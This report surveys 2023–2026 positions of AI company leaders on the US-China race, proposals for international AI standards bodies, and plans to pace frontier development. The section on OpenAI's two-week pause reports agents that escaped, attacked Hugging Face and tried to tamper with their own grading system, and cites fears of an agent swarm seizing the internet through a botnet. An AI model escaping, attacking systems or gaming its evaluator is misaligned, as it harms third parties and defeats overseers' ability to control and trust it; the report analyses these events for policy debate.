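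The audience in Beijing applauded loudly, and Global Times reported the speech favourably. It also quoted Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who expected cooperation in some areas but thought an international rule would be hard to agree on while some Americans were "hyping China threat".

Reactions in the United States were mixed. Trivium China's *The better AI angels of our nature* (2023), a briefing for people who follow Chinese policy, described the speech as a sign that technology leaders on both sides of the Pacific wanted more cooperation. A hostile article on the conservative site Hot Air, *OpenAI CEO pushes for "global cooperation" with CCP on AI* (2023), presented it as an offer to share knowledge with the Chinese Communist Party. Altman had addressed researchers, but his host had government funding, and an American politician could reasonably ask how anyone would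 share research with Chinese scientists without sharing it with the Chinese state. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva eleven months later, but there is no evidence that the speech led to them.

### The change of tone

In July 2024, Altman wrote in *The Washington Post* that the future of AI would belong either to the United States and its allies or to authoritarian governments that would use it to expand their power, and that there was "no third option". He called for an American-led coalition, which would need better security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms. He now described China, which he had presented as a source of talent in the Beijing speech, as a competitor that planned to lead the world in AI by 2030.

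He had not completely dropped the earlier idea. In the part on norms, he wrote that the United States would have to engage with China and keep up a dialogue, and he again mentioned an IAEA for AI as one possible model.

Amodei set out a fuller strategy that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente" in which a group of democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to the necessary chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* described the offer to authoritarian countries as a carrot and a stick. They could become democracies and share the economic benefits of AI, or they could face a stronger, AI-equipped military. This is a kind of negotiation with China, but it is about who wins, whereas a safety standard that both countries kept would not require either to change its system of government.

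In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). Many commentators took R1 as evidence that export controls on chips had failed.

Amodei argued in an essay that month that R1 made the controls more important. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was already falling about fourfold a year, so it was no surprise that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older for less money. Companies spend such savings on building better models, he argued, so they still want as many chips as they can get. He expected that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would require millions of chips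 and probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.

From this Amodei drew two possible futures. If China could get millions of chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might put more of its effort into military uses. If China could not, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with such AI, at least for a time. They might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI would help them build better AI. Amodei wanted Washington to tighten and enforce the controls to bring about the second future, and he did not propose a joint safety rule.

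Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Its chairman, the Republican Ted Cruz, said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, also wanted America to win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes both senators and Altman's request for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Altman also opposed requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a powerful model, because he thought it would badly damage the American lead. Almost two years earlier, he had asked another Senate panel for an agency to license such models.

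### Whether Altman contradicted himself

A defender of Altman could argue that his positions were consistent, because he supported a rule for every country in 2023 and opposed a rule for Americans alone in 2025.

His own 2023 proposals do not fit this defence well. OpenAI's post proposed that individual countries enforce the rules before an international agency did, and he asked the Senate for an American licensing agency. In 2025 he opposed the kind of national measure he had earlier suggested as a step towards an international one.

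OpenAI considered the models of 2023 about as risky as other internet technologies, and wanted licences and audits only for much more capable ones. A better defence of Altman is that he could have believed in 2025 that no model had yet reached that level. But OpenAI had never said what the level was, so nobody could check whether he was keeping to his original position or raising the threshold as his models improved.

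His views on China changed less than his views on American law. He still recommended dialogue with Beijing in July 2024, and he called again for an international body like the IAEA in February 2026. But he now wanted American leadership to come first and the common institution later.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 cannot explain the change, because Altman's article appeared six months earlier. OpenAI's business needs are a more likely influence. It wanted data centres, electricity and favourable rules, and the race with China was an argument for all of them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that OpenAI also used the race to argue against restrictions on training models with copyrighted material. Copyright has little to do with AI safety, so here OpenAI was using the race to protect its business.

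### Whether Amodei did

A Fortune commentary, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, accused Amodei of having "stoked a narrative of an arms race" while his company emphasised safety in the United States.

These two positions are easier to reconcile if a large lead gives a country time to be careful, as Aschenbrenner argued in 2024, because chip controls are then a safety measure as well as a way to hold back a rival. Amodei also did not use China as a reason to reject American rules. In June 2025, he publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, although supporters were promoting it as a way to beat China. The chip controls happened to hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but he opposed the ban even though it would have spared Anthropic some regulation.

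In his January 2025 essay, Amodei hoped that the US lead would become permanent. A country can instead use a lead to slow down or to negotiate better terms, but either use gives up some of its advantage. Chinese leaders who read the essay would have had good reason to doubt a later US offer to slow down together, since the US might only be waiting until it could no longer lose.

"Lead first, then negotiate from strength" fairly describes what Amodei proposed in 2026, when he combined pacing with measures to preserve the American lead. It describes his position in early 2025 less accurately, because he had explained how to get the lead but not what he would offer China once the United States had it. Altman's July 2024 article had at least included talks with Beijing.

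### How companies used the race in lobbying

Other executives had been using the argument for years before Altman and Amodei did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, studied its history with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in the paper *When the Chips Are Down*. They collected cases from newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings, and traced which policies companies had used the race to support. Liu described the research in Transformer, an AI news publication that Hashim edits.

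The earliest cases came after China announced in 2017 that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after the data firm Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' information. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Two years earlier, he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.

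Military suppliers cited the race to argue for more spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. The department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

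The race with China was an argument for government intervention and chip export restrictions under President Biden, and then for less regulation under President Trump. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu that in Washington you could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

People who use the argument have said it works. According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen has described policymakers who favoured regulation until he brought up China, then talked about beating the Chinese. Supporters of the ten-year ban on state laws relied heavily on the argument. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes a trade association leader, a lobbyist and a set of advertisements that all presented the ban as necessary to stay ahead of China.

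The campaigning has continued. In May 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that a group called Build American AI was spreading favourable messages about AI and fears about China. A political fund associated with the group had received money from Greg Brockman, who had co-written OpenAI's call for an international inspectorate three years earlier. The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online presented her report as proof that Americans were inventing a Chinese threat in *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026).

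These cases show that companies used the argument about China, but not how much difference it made. The Pentagon would probably have spent more on AI as the technology improved, whatever Scale AI told Congress. Cases in which a company mentioned China and got what it wanted are also easier to notice than failures, and there have been large failures. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, despite the warnings about China.

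Motives are hard to establish too, and Liu accepted that some of those making the argument sincerely believe it. Her article also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close links with Anthropic and funded some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's chip policy. The article criticised that policy and Amodei's part in promoting it, so there is little sign that the funding softened it.

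Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further in an earlier paper of his own, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that Chinese leaders did not describe AI in those terms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes at length his view that the real race to AGI was among companies based mostly in the United States. He concluded that the story of a race with China to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes with approval.

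### The reply that the rivalry is real

"US-associated actors" include the American government, which had its own reasons to worry about China. Yujia He and Richard Heeks reviewed the academic and policy literature in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* and found that officials and policy commentators had done most to spread the idea of an AI cold war. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) called the fear of a world dominated by China one of the few beliefs Trump and Biden shared.

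The government's view is hard to separate from the industry's, though. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, an official body that recommended tighter controls and much more military spending in 2021, and many of its members came from the technology industry. Companies could influence how Washington understood the rivalry even if they did not invent it.

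David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that Beijing could build AI into a system of government with few restraints and then export that system to other countries. He also pointed to China's engineers, its energy supply and a state that can direct resources to strategic technologies. These concerns would apply even if China were not trying to build superintelligence first, because a government could use ordinary AI for surveillance or weapons, and its rivals would have reason to object.

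Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba, like American developers, talk about reaching AGI, which weakens the claim that only Americans are racing. But they spend far less. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A companion Brookings article, *China is running multiple AI races*, found that limited resources and government policy had led Chinese developers to compete in other ways.

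So the rivalry is real, and companies did not create it. But the lobbying argument depends on a stronger claim, that China is pursuing the same goal and is close enough to reach it first if American companies have to follow safety rules. The evidence for that claim was much weaker in 2025, and the claim would not hold for every rule. For example, requiring a company to publish its safety tests would delay it far less than limiting how much compute it could use.

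## Proposals for an international standards body

By the spring of 2026, leaders of the main American companies were again asking for international rules. Between May and September, OpenAI, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis described ways for governments to test frontier models against common standards. All three wanted the United States to go first, but they disagreed about China's role and about whether anyone would have the power to block the release of a model that failed the tests.

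### A seat for China

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, made the most direct offer to China. On 13 May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, he told reporters in Washington that OpenAI would support a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. He compared it to the IAEA, to which China belongs, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He said one way to build it would be to connect CAISI with the AI safety institutes that other countries were creating.

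The IAEA comparison does not fit the proposed method very well, because IAEA inspectors enter nuclear sites under agreements signed by states, whereas CAISI tests models that developers submit voluntarily. Linking CAISI to similar offices abroad would produce shared tests but no power to inspect. Lehane, who was answering a question about the summit, did not specify what members would have to do or how much control American leadership would involve. White House officials had already indicated that they would reject global governance of AI, which was a domestic obstacle to his proposal.

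### A coalition without China

In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to start with America's allies by forming a coalition of democracies. Its members would trade advanced chips and chipmaking equipment freely and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would also adopt compatible rules for testing dangerous models, share the economic benefits of AI and help defend one another. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would have no central regulator.

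China would start outside the coalition, under export controls that Amodei wanted Washington and its allies to expand and tighten. It could join later, since the coalition would admit "less naturally aligned" countries that were willing to meet its standards. Amodei hoped that the whole world would eventually join.

Those standards go well beyond safety testing. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposed for the United States, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing and tighter limits on bulk surveillance. To join, the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up tools of political control, and the essay describes no way for a country to accept only the safety rules. Amodei combines the two because he fears a permanent AI-run dictatorship as well as an accident. Under this proposal, the United States and China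 could agree completely about biological weapons and still have no common standard.

He separated the two questions in September, when he spoke to the UN Security Council by video. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists his four requests: agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. China could accept any of these without changing its system of government.

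The June G7 summit in Évian, France, might have been a place to start Amodei's coalition, since the G7's members are large democracies. In *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*, OpenAI announced a narrower aim for its visit, which was to discuss the safety of young people who use AI and the company's call for an international institute on the subject. Such an institute could improve the rules for chatbots, but it would have little to do with whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

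### Access in return for following the rules

In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, Sam Altman proposed "a US-led international forum" of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. The forum would set standards and provide impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). It would also make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. Altman argued that no single country should dominate AI, which is hard to reconcile with US leadership of the forum unless other members could overrule the United States.

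Altman's condition concerns what a country does, not its system of government, so China could qualify. His offer of guaranteed access to the best models would greatly benefit a country with no frontier developer, but it is worth least to China, which has several developers whose models are only months behind and free to download. Advanced chips would be a much more attractive reward, but Altman could not promise them while Washington restricted their export.

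### Who could stop a release

Anthropic published a proposal for American legislation alongside Amodei's essay. It would require an independent evaluator, either a government agency or a private firm under government supervision, to test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model or force the company to withdraw it. Amodei compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it.

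OpenAI had published its own plan, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, eight days earlier. Under the plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend changes, but its role was "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). A company could therefore release a model that CAISI considered dangerous, though OpenAI also wanted some form of accountability for companies that broke their safety obligations. The Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), found that policymakers would still have to build most of what the system needed to work.

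Both plans concern American law, but they also show what each company would want other countries to copy. China could more easily accept OpenAI's version, since sharing test results takes no decision away from Beijing. Anthropic's version could keep a dangerous model off the market, but it would give American officials a power they might use against Chinese competitors. Amodei anticipated part of this problem and wanted to limit the power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism, though a Chinese company might not trust an American agency to respect those protections.

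### Hassabis's standards body, step by step

Hassabis published the most detailed plan on 14 July, while chief executive of Google DeepMind. In the same role, he had called for a joint international research centre in February 2025 and a conditional pause in January 2026. The plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes an organisation that would start as an American one, although the headline of Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) made it sound international.

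He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The AI standards body would also answer to the federal government. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the industry would provide most of its money. It would work as follows:

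1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold for them. A model that meets the threshold is "Frontier-class", and the organisation that built it is a "Frontier Lab".
2. The body encourages each Frontier Lab to publish technical details of its models, secure its computers, vet important staff and spend enough on safety research.
3. The laboratory voluntarily shares each new frontier model up to 30 days before release.
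4. The body tests the model with help from federal agencies and national laboratories. It measures the model's skill at hacking, its usefulness for making biological weapons and other serious dangers, and looks for signs that the model deceives people or evades its safeguards.
5. After release, the laboratory works with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.
6. Once the tests have proved reliable, they become compulsory, and a frontier model has to pass them before it can enter the US market.
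7. If the danger is serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the Frontier Labs.

Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every three months at first. Laboratories would help design the early tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

The phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a laboratory that shared its model two days before release would still comply. If the testers took all 30 days and the company would otherwise have released the model immediately, the American lead over a Chinese company that skipped the tests would fall from the 93 days that Raschka measured in December to about 63. Later releases would not reduce the lead further, because each American model would also be 30 days late.

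The choice of threshold also affects which Chinese models would be covered. A regulator can apply Anthropic's compute threshold before training starts, but that threshold might miss a Chinese model made capable by distillation or an efficient design. Hassabis's benchmarks would catch a capable model regardless of how it was made, but he wanted the body to keep raising the threshold as AI improved. If it rose with the best American models, a Chinese model three months behind them might never count as frontier-class, even if it had an ability that had alarmed the testers three months earlier. A fixed threshold for each dangerous ability would avoid this problem.

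Hassabis wrote that the framework could cover open and closed models from any country. He hoped it would lead to shared international standards, but he did not explain how an American organisation would become an international one. He also gave foreign governments no seats on its board. A Chinese company would have to pass tests that American security agencies helped run. It could become a Frontier Lab just by building a good enough model, but the organisation could not make it join a slowdown.

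### Standards for AI that improves itself

OpenAI published its next proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September, three days before Xi visited the White House. The company asked the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models, including ones for recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe.

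*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes three areas that the standards could cover. The first is how close a company is to self-improving AI and how much of its research already runs without people. The second is human oversight, including which automated research should trigger an immediate review by a person. The third is incidents, with a common severity scale and reporting rules.

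CAISI and national industry bodies would lead the work, but they could not license models or approve their release. Each government would decide whether to write the standards into law. This makes the standards easier to agree on, but it leaves a large gap for AI self-improvement, because only the company knows how many experiments its AI agents ran without supervision. Unless a government required access to the laboratory, the standard would depend on companies reporting honestly.

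OpenAI had sounded more ambitious earlier that month, when it promised in *AI policy window* to advocate compatible international ways of "determining when and how development should slow or stop". The 21 September proposal would give governments better evidence for such a decision but would not commit them to making one. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits, as Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

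The September proposal was also less welcoming to China than Lehane had been in May. OpenAI suggested building on institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It also pointed to an international network that CAISI had set up in 2024, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). China is not on the list, although a technical standard would not in itself exclude it. OpenAI said the standards should not favour any country. But it also told American readers that leading now would decide whether the United States "shapes the global AI framework", as Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* reported. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* described cooperation among the institutes as a way for "democracies and like-minded nations"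 to share evaluations.

*OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asked whether Beijing would trust the United States to define global standards. Beijing has little reason to trust CAISI in particular, which has instructions to ensure American dominance of such standards. China has also proposed an international AI organisation of its own.

Altman used more neutral language when he addressed the UN Security Council two days later. He said that countries that compete and "don't always like each other very much" had come together before in the face of a powerful technology and should do so again, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for common standards for testing models, assessing risks and keeping people in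 charge, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels among governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure.

Verifying compliance goes further than OpenAI's post. A country can comply only with what it has agreed to do, and under the 21 September proposal a standard would bind nobody until a government adopted it. Altman also told the Council that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Such a rule would apply before any release test, but he did not say who would judge the case.

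### The plans compared

| Plan (2026) | Who would hold authority | If a model fails its tests | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane, May | A US-led global body, perhaps built from national institutes | Not specified | A member |
| Amodei and Anthropic, June | Each member government | The government can block or reverse the release | Outside at first; could join by meeting standards on both safety and repression |
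| Altman, July | A US-led forum of governments and experts | Not specified, but only those who follow the rules get access to the technology | Eligible if it follows the rules |
| Hassabis, July | A US standards body under federal oversight | No penalty at first; later, no entry to the US market | No seat, but the tests could cover its models |
| OpenAI, September | National governments, using shared technical standards | Each government decides | Not among the ten countries whose institutes OpenAI named |

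### A Chinese model that nobody sells in America

Suppose a company in Hangzhou with no American office or customers publishes the weights of a powerful model on a Chinese website. Within days, thousands of Americans have downloaded it, and American cloud companies are running it for their clients.

Hassabis's standards body could download the model and test it without the developer's help, much as the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3. But the test would come after the release, and the developer would have no American sales to lose if the model failed. Congress could extend the rule to cloud companies, which do have large American sales to lose. That would keep the model out of many American businesses but would not remove copies from private computers or stop a criminal in another country from using one to attack an American hospital.

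Anthropic's version would have the same limits, because no government can recall a model file that thousands of people already have. The coalition's chip policy would take effect earlier, by making such a model harder to train, and would not need the developer's consent. But it would hold back careful and reckless Chinese developers equally, so it would give neither a reason to test their models.

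Altman's forum could deny the company access to American models, which would hurt it if it used them to write code or produce training data. However, American companies are already trying to block Chinese developers from harvesting their models' outputs, so the forum's denial might add little.

Under OpenAI's September proposal, institutes in several countries could test the model and report their results on the same scale. Banks and hospitals would then know what to prepare for. Anyone could keep using the model unless a government had written the standard into law.

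Only the Chinese government could reliably stop the company from publishing the weights. The body Lehane proposed is the only one of the five that would have included China from the start, but China would also have to accept a common rule for release, and Lehane did not propose one.

### The nuclear comparison

Lehane's comparison with the IAEA mixes two of the agency's separate jobs. The agency publishes nuclear power safety standards, which countries can generally choose whether to adopt, and it inspects nuclear material under binding agreements. OpenAI's 2023 call for an inspectorate resembled the inspections, while its September 2026 proposal is much closer to the voluntary standards.

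Nuclear inspections work partly because a bomb needs a physical material that inspectors can measure. If some of a country's enriched uranium disappears, its records should show a shortage. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the theft creates no shortage. The chips used for training are a better equivalent to uranium because they fill large buildings, use a lot of electricity and come from a small number of suppliers.

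Altman's offer of access resembles the nuclear bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The history of that bargain does not suggest that a similar offer would win over China. The promise of technology was most useful with countries that had not yet built a bomb. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and joined the IAEA only in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992.

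### The aviation comparison

Amodei and OpenAI both used aviation as an example, but for different parts of the system. Amodei cited the FAA, which has legal power over aircraft in the United States. International standards come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency to which the United States and China both belong. National authorities, rather than ICAO, certify aircraft, and a country that departs from an ICAO standard has to notify the agency. OpenAI wanted a similar arrangement, in which countries share technical standards and keep their own authority.

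The international aviation system lets national regulators disagree. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. An AI agreement could likewise let each country suspend a model that the other still allowed.

Countries can refuse landing to aircraft that don't meet international aviation standards, so airlines and manufacturers follow the standards in order to do business abroad. Open-weight AI models can spread across borders without a government's permission. AI testing is also less mature than aircraft testing. Engineers can calculate the load at which a wing should break and confirm it in a test, whereas testers can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability but find it very hard to prove that it doesn't.

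### The financial comparison

FINRA can fine a brokerage firm or expel it from the business because American law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join it. Hassabis's body would have no such power while its tests were voluntary, so the comparison fits only the later stage, when a model would have to pass the tests before entering the market. Even then, the body would have difficulty disciplining the company in Hangzhou, just as FINRA cannot discipline a foreign broker that has no business in the United States.

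Another difference is that FINRA regulates about 3,000 firms, so it can expel one with little loss of income. A body that depended on five or six AI companies for most of its budget would find it harder to fail one of their models. Hassabis's independent board members would help, and so would a compulsory fee that did not depend on test results.

OpenAI drew a comparison with international financial stability, where countries have agreed on common standards without creating a world regulator. The Basel Committee, for example, writes standards for how much capital banks should hold, which have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. The committee began in 1974 with a small group of rich countries and admitted China in 2009, which gives some support to starting an AI standards body without China and adding it later. But that took 35 years, and none of the developers thinks the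 world has nearly that long. By 2009, China's large banks were also expanding abroad and needed the trust of foreign regulators. An AI developer that gives its models away and earns its money in China needs that trust much less.

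## Proposals to slow frontier development together

Experts need months or years to agree on a standard, and testers need time to apply it. By the summer of 2026, many people at the American companies feared that their models would soon improve too fast for either. Employees asked for the means to slow the whole industry down, and Anthropic's chief executive then proposed a way to do it. He wanted China to take part eventually and also wanted tighter limits on the chips it could buy.

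### The staff letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Since no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

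The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which governments could build and never use. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not name China, although some press accounts suggest otherwise. An international effort would achieve little without China, but the signatories did not say which countries should take part. They gave no examples of the technical and governance tools involved. A technical tool might measure how much of a company's research its models carry out, and a governance tool might be an agreed procedure for deciding when to slow down.

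The statement had about 1,100 signatures at first and 1,171 by 29 July. The number later passed 1,200, and Fist and Khan put it at more than 1,300 in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Anthropic (Jared Kaplan) and Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao), as well as Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Amodei also signed, and is the only chief executive among the first 20 names shown on the statement's website.

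Some signatories added personal comments, which show that they wanted different things. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote of a "possible need" for coordination and hoped that laboratories would start designing it before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought that no company or country would stop alone and that people had to slow the race together to survive. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who signed as a foreign national, considered American support vital to the liberties of the free world. Schulman could keep the tools in case they were needed, while Gao would presumably want to use them as soon as they existed.

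Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress wrote that the request rests on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating their research, that this would be very dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good remedy. They were unsure how soon the danger would arrive but favoured preparing for it, provided the preparations would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter from their official accounts. The same day, Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The Center for American Progress, a think tank, warned that important groups might ignore the idea until Washington or Beijing showed interest, and wanted the United States to raise it at the September talks.

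### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped and hundreds of them attacked the platform. The agents also tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. The employees' statement did not mention the break-in, so it is unclear how many people signed because of it. The break-in's influence on what OpenAI and Amodei did next is clearer.

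In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also put its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

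According to *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, Altman said that "the entire field will have to coordinate on shared safety standards" but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. A reader of that piece pointed out that the company had paused only some of its training, for only two weeks. Holland & Knight add that OpenAI also stopped work on its next model, Astra, which it has since released. The episode shows that a leading developer can slow down without an agreement, at least for a few weeks and after its own accident.

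At the start of September, Pachocki went further, asking AI companies to slow down voluntarily and calling for mandatory safety rules, while OpenAI described how its models were speeding up its research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Days later, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and publicly warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone.

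### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which persuaded him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He based this timeframe on personal judgment, not a measured trend.

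He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, and he thought that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

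His plan had three steps, which governments and companies did not have to take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
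3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic took on the first step alone, and Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express column, the public policy specialist Aditya Sinha objected that a bank examiner works for the regulator, whereas Anthropic invites its evaluators, contracts with them and keeps a narrow power to remove material from their reports. The examiner can therefore publish or act on an unwelcome finding with much less fear of losing the job.

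The second step could take several forms. A model that showed a specified dangerous ability, such as breaking into software at a certain success rate, might have to pass specified safety checks before its developer trained it further or released it. Companies could also limit the compute they used, the kinds of training they ran or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei thought regulation would work best because it would cover American companies that refused to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to set voluntary standards meanwhile, and he asked the government to mediate or waive competition law where necessary.

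For the third step, Sinha describes four levels. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which would require little of China beyond what it already accepts for biological weapons in general. A higher level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei modeled on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles. The highest is a full pause. A Chinese company could keep its present research plans under the biological weapons ban but would have to change them under a speed limit or a pause.

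Amodei's position on a pause has been unclear. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi took this to mean an American pause that China did not join, and asked Amodei to state plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. The answer matters for negotiations because China has little reason to discuss a pause that its proposer would refuse even if everyone else agreed.

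### Slowing down while holding China back

Amodei wants China to cooperate, but he also wants Washington to make it harder for China to compete. In September, he backed restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In his November essay, he said the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and he supported three chip bills in Congress.

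The two aims fit together if, as Amodei believes, democracies can safely slow down only for as long as their lead lasts. He wants an extra year or two, which is longer than nearly every estimate of that lead. The United States could gain the remaining time if China also slowed down or fell further behind. Chip controls are meant to widen the lead while diplomats seek a joint slowdown, and the controls do not depend on Beijing keeping a promise. A larger lead could also avoid a destabilising "neck-and-neck" race, as Anthropic had argued in May.

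Sinha argued that the two aims conflict. He used a mathematical model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The model describes a race between two players and has four variables: the gap between the players, the advantage the winner gains, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on these variables, both players pause, both race, or both want to pause but do not trust each other. In the fourth case, the leader pauses and the player behind speeds up to overtake it.

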